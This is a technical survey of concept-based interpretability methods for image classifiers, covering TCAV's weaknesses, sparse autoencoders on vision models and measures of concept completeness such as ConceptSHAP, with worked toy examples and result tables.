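Goyal and colleagues could calculate a concept's exact effect when they controlled how the images were made. In one dataset, a classifier had to tell horizontal from vertical bars, and the concept was the colour red. In another, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene. They trained separate classifiers on versions of each dataset in which the concept was more or less common in one class than in the other.

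| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The two columns use different scales, so their numbers should not match. A causal effect of 0 means that the concept makes no difference, while the neutral TCAV score is about 0.5. Even allowing for this, TCAV indicated an effect of colour in the first row, where there was none, and gave nearly the same score to effects of 0.33 and 0.69. When 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, the network still learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score was 1.

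Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pairs of images that differ in a single concept, since ordinary photographs don't come in such pairs. The generator takes a label, a setting for the concept and a list of random numbers. Switching only the concept setting gives two nearly identical images. For the three pasted-object rows above, this method estimated effects of 0.15, 0.31 and 0.65, close to the true values. A variant that starts from a real photograph did worse, estimating 0.35 where the true effect was 0.69.

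An image generator trained on photographs in which concepts occur together may add a car when told to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the label itself, treated as a concept, has a large effect and that a random dummy concept has almost none. They acknowledge that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong. Other researchers later made paired images to test sparse autoencoders.

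### One concept, two photo collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both parts of the Broden dataset. For 60 of the 123 units they compared, the two sets produced very different Network Dissection labels. Unit 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The unit's overlap with the other set's label was usually too low to pass Network Dissection's threshold, so most of these differences were not cases of a unit responding to both concepts.

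They also trained concept vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined collections. Each vector recognised its concept well within its own collection, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. The collections differ in what they show. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Chance differences between samples also push vectors apart in a high-dimensional space, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, a user with only one collection couldn't have known that the other would produce a different vector. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) found that small changes to the probe images can alter concept scores even when the collection stays the same.

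Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were generally harder for a linear classifier to learn from a network's activations than the classes they help to explain. This casts doubt on explanations such as "toilet" for "bathroom", which suggest that the network first detects a toilet and then infers the room. On a score that adjusts for how rare each concept is, the median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene labels they help to explain. For the bird attributes used in concept bottleneck models, the median was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" itself scored 43.3%, while the five concepts with the most weight in its explanation, including "toilet" and "shower", scored between 9.6% and 39.9%.

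This comparison favours the scene labels, because a whole network was trained on them, while only a linear classifier on fixed activations was trained on the concepts. A network could also combine several unreliable signs into a reliable label. The result is a good reason to doubt an explanation that depends on a barely detectable concept, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then gave 125 people either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or a set of example images. People in the concept groups marked which concepts they saw in a photograph, and a program used their answers to score each of four scene labels. These participants then guessed which label the classifier had chosen.

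| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Longer lists made people slower and less accurate at spotting concepts, but no worse at guessing the label. When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The team's recommended limit of 32 is therefore based largely on stated preferences.

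### Layers, mixtures and positions

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues examined three ways in which a vector can mislead even when its linear classifier is accurate.

The first is that vectors for the same concept in two layers can have different effects. Suppose *f* is the part of the network between the layers. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every image with activations *a* in the earlier layer,

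f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Nicolson and colleagues proved that adding a vector v₁ to the input of a layer *f* always changes the output by the same vector v₂ only if *f* is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats at intervals of v₁. Ordinary layers are unlikely to have this form. For example, if f(a) = max(0, a − 2) and v₁ = 1, adding v₁ has no effect when *a* is 0 but raises the output by 1 when *a* is 3, so no single v₂ fits both cases.

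TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other. In a network trained on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although linear classifiers detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the layers were evenly split for only 2.1% of concept-class pairs, but at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for 14%.

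A vector can also represent a mixture of concepts, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained one network on images with every combination of colour and shape, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. They trained both to recognise striped triangles. The "red" vector was more similar to the "triangle" vector in the second network than in the first, and "red" got a high TCAV score there. But the second network recognised all 2,374 striped-triangle images in the test set, so it probably did not use redness. The "red" vector also pointed partly away from "blue" and "green", since a shape has only one colour, so a step along it means less blue and less green as well as more red.

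Finally, a vector can depend on position. In a convolutional layer, the size of the vector's weights at each position shows which parts of the image matter to the concept. Probe images with stripes only on the left produced vectors with weights near zero on the right. Nicolson and colleagues tested such vectors on a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left. The vector for "stripes on the left" scored highly, while the one for "stripes on the right" often scored no better than random vectors, as it should for this network.

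"Explaining Explainability: Recommendations for Effective Use of Concept Activation Vectors" recommends testing several layers, comparing vectors for related concepts, and mapping the weights by position. It applies all three checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random skin images as the comparison set, linear classifiers recognised the medical signs with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the comparison set was images in which doctors had marked the sign as absent. The TCAV scores looked much as a doctor would expect, with irregular signs counting towards malignancy.

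But with the second comparison set, the vectors for opposite signs were often the most similar pairs. "Regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity with only one other concept, "irregular vascular structures", probably because both differed from the "absent" images in the same way. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could support an interpretation of the scores, a problem that the scores alone would not have revealed.

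### Repairing a vector

A simple remedy in the toy case is to use empty roads as the comparison images. The difference is then (6, 0, 4) − (2, 0, 4) = (4, 0, 0), which represents only the wheel. This works only when the user has thought of the other things that appear with the concept and can photograph them separately.

Training vectors with outlines of the object is another way to exclude the background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained vectors to mark the pixels that belong to a concept, giving each channel the same weight at every position. Accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on random backgrounds but fell from 0.83 to 0.73 on normal images. The share of positive evidence on the object rose only from 16% to 23%. The outlines also changed what the vectors represented. The usual "car" vector responded to wheels and roads, while the one trained with outlines responded to shiny metal.

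*Navigating Neural Space* attributes a different error to the linear classifier. The classifier is trained to separate two sets as well as possible, so its direction may include signals unrelated to the concept. Suppose bright lighting raises channels 1 and 3 of the toy classifier equally, in photographs with and without wheels. Subtracting channel 3 from channel 1 cancels the lighting and makes wheels easier to detect, so training may produce the direction (1, 0, −1). The "police van" logit has a sensitivity of 0.71 along this direction instead of 2. The paper proposes pattern-based vectors. In the simplest case, these are the difference between the two sets' averages, which Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend. Lighting is the same in both sets on average, so this difference is (1, 0, 0).

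But this method doesn't remove the road, because roads really are more common in the wheel photographs. In tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, such vectors had an accuracy of only 0.54 on random backgrounds.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the vectors after training, using a penalty that pushes them towards right angles with each other while trying to preserve what each one detects. Adding or removing one concept then affects the others less. But the true concept directions may not be at right angles. In the toy classifier, the true wheel and road directions, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2), have a cosine similarity of 0.45. Removing the entire road component from the wheel vector would leave (0.8, 0, −0.4), which isn't the direction in which a wheel moves the activations.

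### Sets of concepts that keep or change a label

A score for each concept also leaves out how concepts work together. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define two kinds of set for a given image:

- A sufficient set keeps the label when one erases every other concept from the activations. They call it an abductive explanation.
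- A label-changing set changes the label when one erases that set and keeps everything else. They call it a contrastive explanation.

Sufficient sets and label-changing sets must both be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. In the toy classifier, the wheel contributes 2 to the "police van" logit, the lettering 4 and the road 2. Suppose the "ambulance" logit is always 5. The sufficient sets are {wheel, lettering} and {lettering, road}, since each adds up to 6. The label-changing sets are {lettering} and {wheel, road}, since erasing either set leaves 4. Erasing only the wheel or only the road does not change the label, so testing one concept at a time would suggest that neither is necessary and miss that the classifier needs at least one of them to keep the label.

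Canizales and colleagues used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. A vocabulary of 300 has about 10⁹⁰ possible sets of concepts, so they needed shortcuts. They assumed that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label, which let them test a set by running the last part of the network once. The assumption fails if a restored concept counts strongly against the label, but they reported evidence that it mostly holds.

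Three algorithms search for minimal sets of concepts that either suffice for an image's label or change it when erased. The simplest tries single concepts and then pairs. The second relies on every sufficient set sharing a concept with every label-changing set, since otherwise erasing the label-changing set would leave the sufficient set intact. It proposes a set that overlaps all the label-changing sets found so far. If the proposed set is sufficient, the algorithm shrinks it until it is minimal. If not, erasing the concepts outside it changes the label, so the algorithm shrinks that group instead. The third takes sets found for one image and tries them on others with the same label.

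The concept "harbour" was enough on its own for some correctly classified images of ships, and "forest" was enough for some images of deer. A single image could have hundreds or thousands of sets of concepts, but ten or fewer sets covered every image in most of the groups that Canizales and colleagues studied.

Which sets are sufficient depends on how one erases a concept. The team's own method removes the part of the activations that lies along the erased vectors and leaves whatever the vocabulary doesn't describe. "Harbour is sufficient" therefore means that harbour is sufficient together with this undescribed remainder. Another method, SpLiCE, rebuilds the activations from a few concepts and omits the erased ones. On photographs of cars, the third search found an average of 548 sufficient sets per image with the team's method and 92 with SpLiCE. For one network, rebuilding the activations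 with SpLiCE often changed the label even when no concepts were erased.

The names can also be wrong. The vectors come from CLIP's representation of captions, and a linear map connects CLIP's activations to those of the classifier. When CLIP itself classified satellite images, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for farmland. The search cannot show whether CLIP uses something close to those vectors or whether the vectors don't represent fairies and coal in satellite images.

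Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, use a stricter definition: a set of units is sufficient only if fixing their activations guarantees the label whatever values the other units take. Suppose the score for "police van" exceeds the score for "ambulance" by 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃, where each activation lies between 0 and 1, and the image's activations are (1, 1, 0). Keeping only unit 2 and setting the others to zero leaves a lead of 2, so unit 2 is sufficient by erasure. It does not guarantee the label, though, because the lead would fall to zero if unit 3 rose to 1. Fixing unit 1 does guarantee the label, because the lead is then at least 3 − 2 = 1.

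When the network's last step is linear, this worst case is easy to calculate for every rival label. The search starts with all the units and drops them one at a time as long as the label stays guaranteed, and the order affects which set remains. On a small network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds, the sets averaged 354 of the 512 units with the most careful order and 434 with an arbitrary one. They are so large partly because the guarantee must cover combinations of activations that no photograph would produce. Hoarau and colleagues call each unit a concept, whether or not people would recognise it as one. They show the chosen units together as a heat map, so a person still has to work out what the units respond to.

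## Sparse autoencoders applied to vision models, 2024 to 2026

CRAFT learns a small dictionary of concepts for one class at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a single dictionary, often with thousands of entries, from images of all classes. Researchers developed SAEs on language models to deal with superposition. Because an SAE takes a list of activations as its input, it can also be applied to a vision transformer, which produces one list per patch just as a language model produces one per token.

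In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1, where earlier researchers had studied a family of curve-detecting units in detail. The SAEs found further curve detectors that filled gaps in the family and were not apparent from single units. This was a useful early test because researchers already knew what a curve detector looks like.

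### Encoder, decoder and TopK

For the activations *x* at one position, an SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of *x* − *b* with a row of weights, where *b* is a constant vector. TopK keeps the *k* largest results and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining latent by its concept vector, a column of W_dec, and adds the products to get x̂, an approximation of *x*. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

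Take the two dog units from the earlier example of superposition. A poodle produces activations of (1, 0), a beagle (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). An SAE with three latents could use the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) in both the encoder and the decoder, with *b* = 0 and *k* = 1:

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | After TopK | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | Latent 1 | (1, 0) |
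| Beagle (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | Latent 2 | (0, 1) |
| Car (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | Latent 3 | (1, 1) |

Each unit responds to both a dog breed and cars. There are more latents than units, which lets each latent respond to only one thing. However, a poodle and a beagle at the same position would still be mistaken for a car.

Sparsity can also break the tie that non-negative matrix factorisation left in the toy classifier. The road's activations are (2, 0, 4). With *k* = 1, a dictionary that contains the road vector reproduces them exactly, while a dictionary of plain channels keeps only channel 3 and leaves a squared error of 4.

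Many earlier SAEs used a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents instead of a fixed *k*. The penalty pushes small values to zero but also shrinks large ones. If a latent's best value without the penalty is 4, a penalty with a weight of 1 lowers it to 3.5, which minimises (4 − z)² + z. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study of language models, used TopK to avoid this shrinkage and found that it also gave a lower error for the same number of active latents.

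### Labelling 6,600 latents by hand

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies SAE latents in all layers of three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from images without labels), and a model trained on labelled images. The SAEs take as input the residual stream, the vector for each patch to which every layer adds its output.

To compare latents with raw units, the researchers drew 640 examples per layer at random from both. They rated each as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people from outside the field also rated examples. Both groups found latents easier to interpret than units in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where some latents responded to features such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

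Raters judged each latent by the images and patches that activated it most, so their ratings provide little information about its weaker responses. The same limitation applies to Network Dissection's units.

The labelled set contained 200 latents per layer, about 6,600 in total. Latents in early layers mostly responded to colours and lines, and those in later layers to objects and their parts. One latent in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted inside a single patch. Another, in a later layer, responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

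Two groups of latents resembled detectors known from other networks. In the second layer, each curve detector responded to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles, much like the curve units in InceptionV1. Position detectors each responded to a certain row, column or patch, whatever the picture showed, and together they covered the whole image. Some units in language models also respond to position.

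### From graffiti, container and wheel to a freight car

The residual replacement model connects these latents into circuits. It treats each latent, averaged over all patches, as a node, and estimates the importance of the connection from a latent *u* to a latent *d* in the next layer as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where *m* is the label's logit minus the average logit, and u′ is the median activation of *u* over the dataset. Suppose a wheel latent has an activation of 3 and a median of 1. If raising it by one unit raises a freight car latent by 0.5, and raising that latent by one unit raises *m* by 2, the connection scores 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.

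The procedure selects the most important latents in the last layer. It then works back to the first layer, selecting the latents in each layer that connect most strongly to those already chosen. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the team also corrected for the noise.

To test a circuit C, the researchers set everything outside it to its median value and computed its faithfulness:

(m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(G) − m(∅))

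where G is the full graph and ∅ is a circuit with no nodes. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces *m*. They varied the number of nodes per layer and reported the area under the resulting curve, averaged over 1,500 ImageNet images:

| Nodes in the circuit | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
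| Selected latents, uncorrected gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

A few latents reproduce the logit much better than the same number of units do. The gradient correction accounts for much of the high scores, and it raised the scores of the units in the supervised transformer even more, from 26.3% to 61.4%.

The evidence for the connections is weaker. Removing a circuit's latents in one layer of the supervised transformer reduced the activation of the circuit's later latents by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits, so much of that activation must come from outside the circuit. The graph also includes a node in each layer for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and these nodes have no interpretation.

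For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained latents for green in the first six layers, then for round shapes and round fruit, and finally for Granny Smiths. For "freight car", a latent for freight cars in a late layer received input from latents for graffiti, containers and wheels. ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti on them, so the graffiti latent was a plausible cause of errors.

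The team looked for misleading cues like this in seven classes, using one photograph per class, and removed the latent responsible for each. They then measured how often a photograph of the real object scored higher than a photograph with only the cue. This rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. The effect of removing the latents is good evidence that the classifier used them. But the experiment removed only misleading cues, so the evidence that the wheel latent is important is still the gradient estimate.

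Removing one latent does not always have much effect. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the last layer of a convolutional network that classifies aircraft. Sharma chose eight latents that responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear and windows, and compared two interventions on the images that activated them most:

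| Intervention | Average fall in the correct logit | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region where the latent is strongest | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the latent to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |

The latents identified regions that mattered, but the classifier hardly depended on any single latent. Several latents may share the evidence about landing gear, and the blurred region also contained other parts of the aircraft. The graffiti test may have been more sensitive because it included photographs in which the cue appeared without the object. A latent's heat map therefore cannot by itself show how much the latent contributes to the label.

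### Different dictionaries from the same images

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that training the same SAE twice on the same activations can produce very different dictionaries. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in the other, where the nearest concept vector had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

To measure this, they paired the vectors of two dictionaries to maximise the average cosine similarity. The results below are for dictionaries of 2,000 concepts from DINOv2, from runs that differed only in random seed. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of matrix factorisation that accept negative activations.

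| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts stay the same and half are new. The same average could also mean that every concept vector had rotated by about 60 degrees. In either case, a user who finds a "wheel" latent in one SAE cannot assume that a second SAE would have one.

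An archetypal SAE restricts each concept vector to a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. In the toy classifier, the activations are (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0), (2, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 0). No weighted average of these points lies along channel 3 alone, so the restriction rules out the dictionary of plain channels. It allows (3, 0, 2), halfway between the wheel and road activations, so a concept vector can stay close to the data and still mix two concepts.

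Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first summarise them as 32,000 cluster centres, C. The relaxed version then uses the dictionary

D = WC + Λ

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small learned correction. In their published code, each vector starts at one of the cluster centres. Runs that share the centres therefore also share a starting point, which probably accounts for some of the stability.

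A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so the team also tested whether it contained directions that the classifier uses. They compared the last layer's weights for each label with the most similar concept vector. With 32,000 concepts, the average similarity on a ResNet-50 was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. On a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the averages were 0.17 and 0.56.

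Another test used collages of four objects, such as gems, taken from a set of 9 to 20. Each SAE had one latent per object in the set, and a latent was scored on how accurately a threshold on its activation predicted whether the object was present. Relaxed archetypal SAEs averaged 94% to 96% and TopK SAEs 81% to 83%. The TopK result is poor, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set.

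*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses class labels to guide the training of its dictionary. Latents are assigned classes from a limited budget, and the loss rewards the activation of latents assigned to the image's class. If an image of a police van activates eight latents and six are assigned to "police van", the score is 0.75. This makes the latents for a known class easier to find, but it organises the dictionary around the supplied labels, which may not match how the original network organises its activations.

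### One wheel, several latents

A wheel in an image usually covers several neighbouring patches, but the standard SAE objective treats each patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this is one reason an SAE may split an object among several latents or leave holes in a latent's map.

Shuffling an image's patch activations doesn't change the sparse autoencoder's loss, so training doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole region over several that cover scattered pieces. But real activations have spatial structure. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its activations better than the same number of random patches from the same image do.

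Spatial-SAE divides the latents at each patch into a smooth part, estimated from the neighbouring patches, and a local part, which is the remainder. The loss penalises squared differences between the smooth parts of adjacent patches. If four patches in a row all activate latent A with a strength of 1, the penalty is zero. If they activate A, B, A and B instead, each of the three borders adds 1² + 1² = 2, for a total of 6. An ordinary SAE would have the same loss for both patterns if they reconstructed the activations equally well.

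On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in 96% of comparisons on average. On DINOv2, Mencattini and colleagues found the best latent for each class of human-labeled image region, then divided that latent's accuracy score by the score of a linear classifier trained on the labels. With Spatial-SAE's penalty, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4% for TopK. A measure of how consistently latents cover a region also rose, from 15.5 to 25.9, but the penalty rewards such consistency almost directly.

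The new SAEs usually reconstructed the activations less accurately, especially details that change from one patch to the next. Mencattini and colleagues consider this minor because most concepts extend over larger areas. But a distant van's wheel may cover only one patch, and a method that favours large smooth regions could miss it. The experiments are good evidence that treating patches independently contributes to fragmentation, though rewarding accurate reconstruction can cause it too.

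### Changing one attribute in a photograph

Goyal and colleagues had measured a concept's effect on a classifier using pairs of images that differ in that one concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to test latents. They created two sets of pairs with an image editor and checked the results by hand. In synCUB, one attribute of a bird changes, for example from a solid to a striped belly. In synCOCO, one kind of object disappears from a scene.

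The method first uses ordinary annotated photographs to match each attribute with up to three latents. It counts an attribute as detected if any of its matched latents is active. Allowing several latents matters because an SAE may represent "striped belly" with one latent for stripes and another for bellies.

The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, then measures whether those latents respond to the edit:

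TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in detection of the attribute an edit adds, and Δ_rem is the average change for the attribute it removes. If detection of stripes rises by 0.3 and detection of a solid belly falls by 0.2, the score is 0.5. A perfect score is 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where edits only remove objects.

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 latents. On birds, larger TopK dictionaries matched the annotations better up to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply, as their latents increasingly correlated with attributes without responding when the attributes changed. On the scenes, three of the four types also responded less well at the largest sizes. The fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, improved up to 2,048 latents but scored lower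 overall.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. They trained their SAEs on fewer than 12,000 bird photographs, or about three for each latent in the largest dictionary, so their advice may not apply to SAEs trained on far more data. In the archetypal SAE study, which used all of ImageNet, larger dictionaries usually matched the classifier's label weights at least as well as smaller ones.

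TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, as a useful measure should. Some older measures failed this check. One, which compares how similar images are before and after encoding, gave untrained SAEs higher scores than trained ones.

### Interpretability metrics that disagree

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked whether common ways of evaluating SAEs agree with each other. They adapted a score from research on language models, where automated naming is easier because the inputs are already text:

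1. Divide each image into 16 squares and have a model write a caption for each.
2. Give a language model the captions and a latent's activations for five images that activate it strongly, and ask what the latent responds to.
3. Give the model this explanation with captions from five other strongly activating images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activations.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

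In a small survey, people did the same task for two latents, one for branches and one for water. Their scores on 14 images correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

The team then calculated seven measures for 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. The SAEs reconstructed at least 89% of the variance in every case, but the average explanation score never exceeded 0.43. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of these correlations were in the opposite direction to the theory's predictions. For example, SAEs with fewer active latents had more similar concept vectors, although the theory predicts that sparse latents have nearly perpendicular vectors. The explanation score did not correlate strongly with any other measure.

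The experiment gives good reason not to treat accurate reconstruction as a sign of interpretability, but some of its details limit what it shows about the other measures. One measure was at its maximum in almost every combination, so it could hardly correlate with anything. The SAEs with a sparsity penalty kept about half their latents active, which is not very sparse. The similarity of their concept vectors was also identical to four decimal places across all three datasets, which suggests that training may barely have changed the dictionaries. A comparison of better-trained SAEs might find more agreement.

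### From activation to intervention

Looking at the images that activate a latent cannot separate properties that always occur together. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, instead change a latent and turn the result back into a picture. For a patch with activations *h*, a latent of strength *z* and a concept vector *w*, the new activations are

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

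The factor γ scales a latent's contribution, so 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. Adding only the resulting change to the original activations avoids introducing the SAE's reconstruction error. A separate decoder then produces an image from the modified activations. One latent responded to pale tail feathers, but the images that activated it most strongly left it unclear whether the bird's pose also mattered. Increasing this latent made the tail whiter. Increasing another latent on photographs of cars made the headlights taller and brighter.

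Gu and colleagues tested whether these pictures improve explanations by asking a language model which of two new photographs would activate a latent more. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2:

| Evidence given to the model | North American birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
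| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Both, with the edited pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The edited pictures helped in seven of eight combinations of dataset and vision model, by up to 1.8 percentage points. Adding weakly activating images helped more, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and requires no image generator. Fong and Vedaldi's objection to judging a unit only by its strongest responses therefore also applies to latents.

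Gu and colleagues also ran the edited pictures back through the vision model to check whether the latent had changed as intended. Latents in single patches moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Latents of the classification token, which the method changes through many patch latents at once, did so 87.0% of the time. The decoder may also add details that usually accompany the intended change, as Goyal and colleagues' image generator could. An edited picture is therefore useful evidence of what a latent represents, but measuring the latent's effect on the label requires a separate test.

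## Measuring whether the concepts reproduce the classifier's output, 2020 to 2026

A list of concepts may leave out something the classifier uses, even if people find every concept on it easy to recognise. One way to check is to discard everything in the activations except the concepts and measure how much of the classifier's output can be recovered.

### A dictionary without the road

With vectors for the wheel, the lettering and the road, the toy classifier's contributions were 2, 4 and 2. Suppose a method finds only the wheel, (1, 0, 0), and the lettering, (0, 1, 0). The road's activations are (2, 0, 4), and the closest combination of these two vectors is 2 × (1, 0, 0). The method therefore records two units of wheel where there is no wheel, and loses the 4 in channel 3.

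| Region | Activations | Wheel | Lettering | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Lettering | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 4 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Road | (2, 0, 4) | 2 | 0 | (0, 0, 4) |
| Sky | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average | (1.5, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Contribution | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The two concepts give a "police van" logit of 7 instead of 8. Comparing the totals shows that something is missing, but it doesn't show that the wheel's contribution has risen from 2 to 3 because it now includes part of the road's.

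*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* reports the part of the output not assigned to any concept as a separate contribution. If two concepts contribute 3 and 4 to an output of 8, the remainder is 1. The sum is exact by construction, even for randomly chosen concepts, so the useful measure is the size of the remainder. MCD needed far fewer concepts to cover a given share of the prediction when each concept could have several directions.

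### Completeness as recovered accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, published in its final form in 2020, measured what is missing by the loss of accuracy. They take the dot product of the activations at each position with each concept vector, and set small values to zero. A two-layer network, trained for this purpose, converts the resulting scores back into activations, and the remaining layers of the original classifier turn those into a label. The completeness of the concepts is

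η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) ÷ (accuracy of the classifier − chance)

With 50 classes, random guessing has an accuracy of 2%. If the classifier's accuracy is 90% and the accuracy using the concepts alone is 68%, completeness is (68 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 0.75.

A set of concepts can be useless for predicting a model's output until the last concept is added. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the output, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. TCAV could miss such concepts because it measures the effect of a small step along one vector at a time.

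To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues introduced ConceptSHAP. It uses Shapley values, which average each concept's gain in completeness over every possible order, as the Shapley–Shubik method does for inputs. For concept *i* out of *m*,

sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other concepts. Suppose the wheel alone has a completeness of 0.2, the lettering alone 0.6, and both together 0.9. The wheel gains 0.2 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so it scores 0.25. The lettering scores 0.65, and the two scores add up to 0.9. ConceptSHAP is the only rule that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable concepts score the same, a concept that never helps scores zero, and the scores of a weighted sum of completeness measures are the weighted sum of the separate scores.

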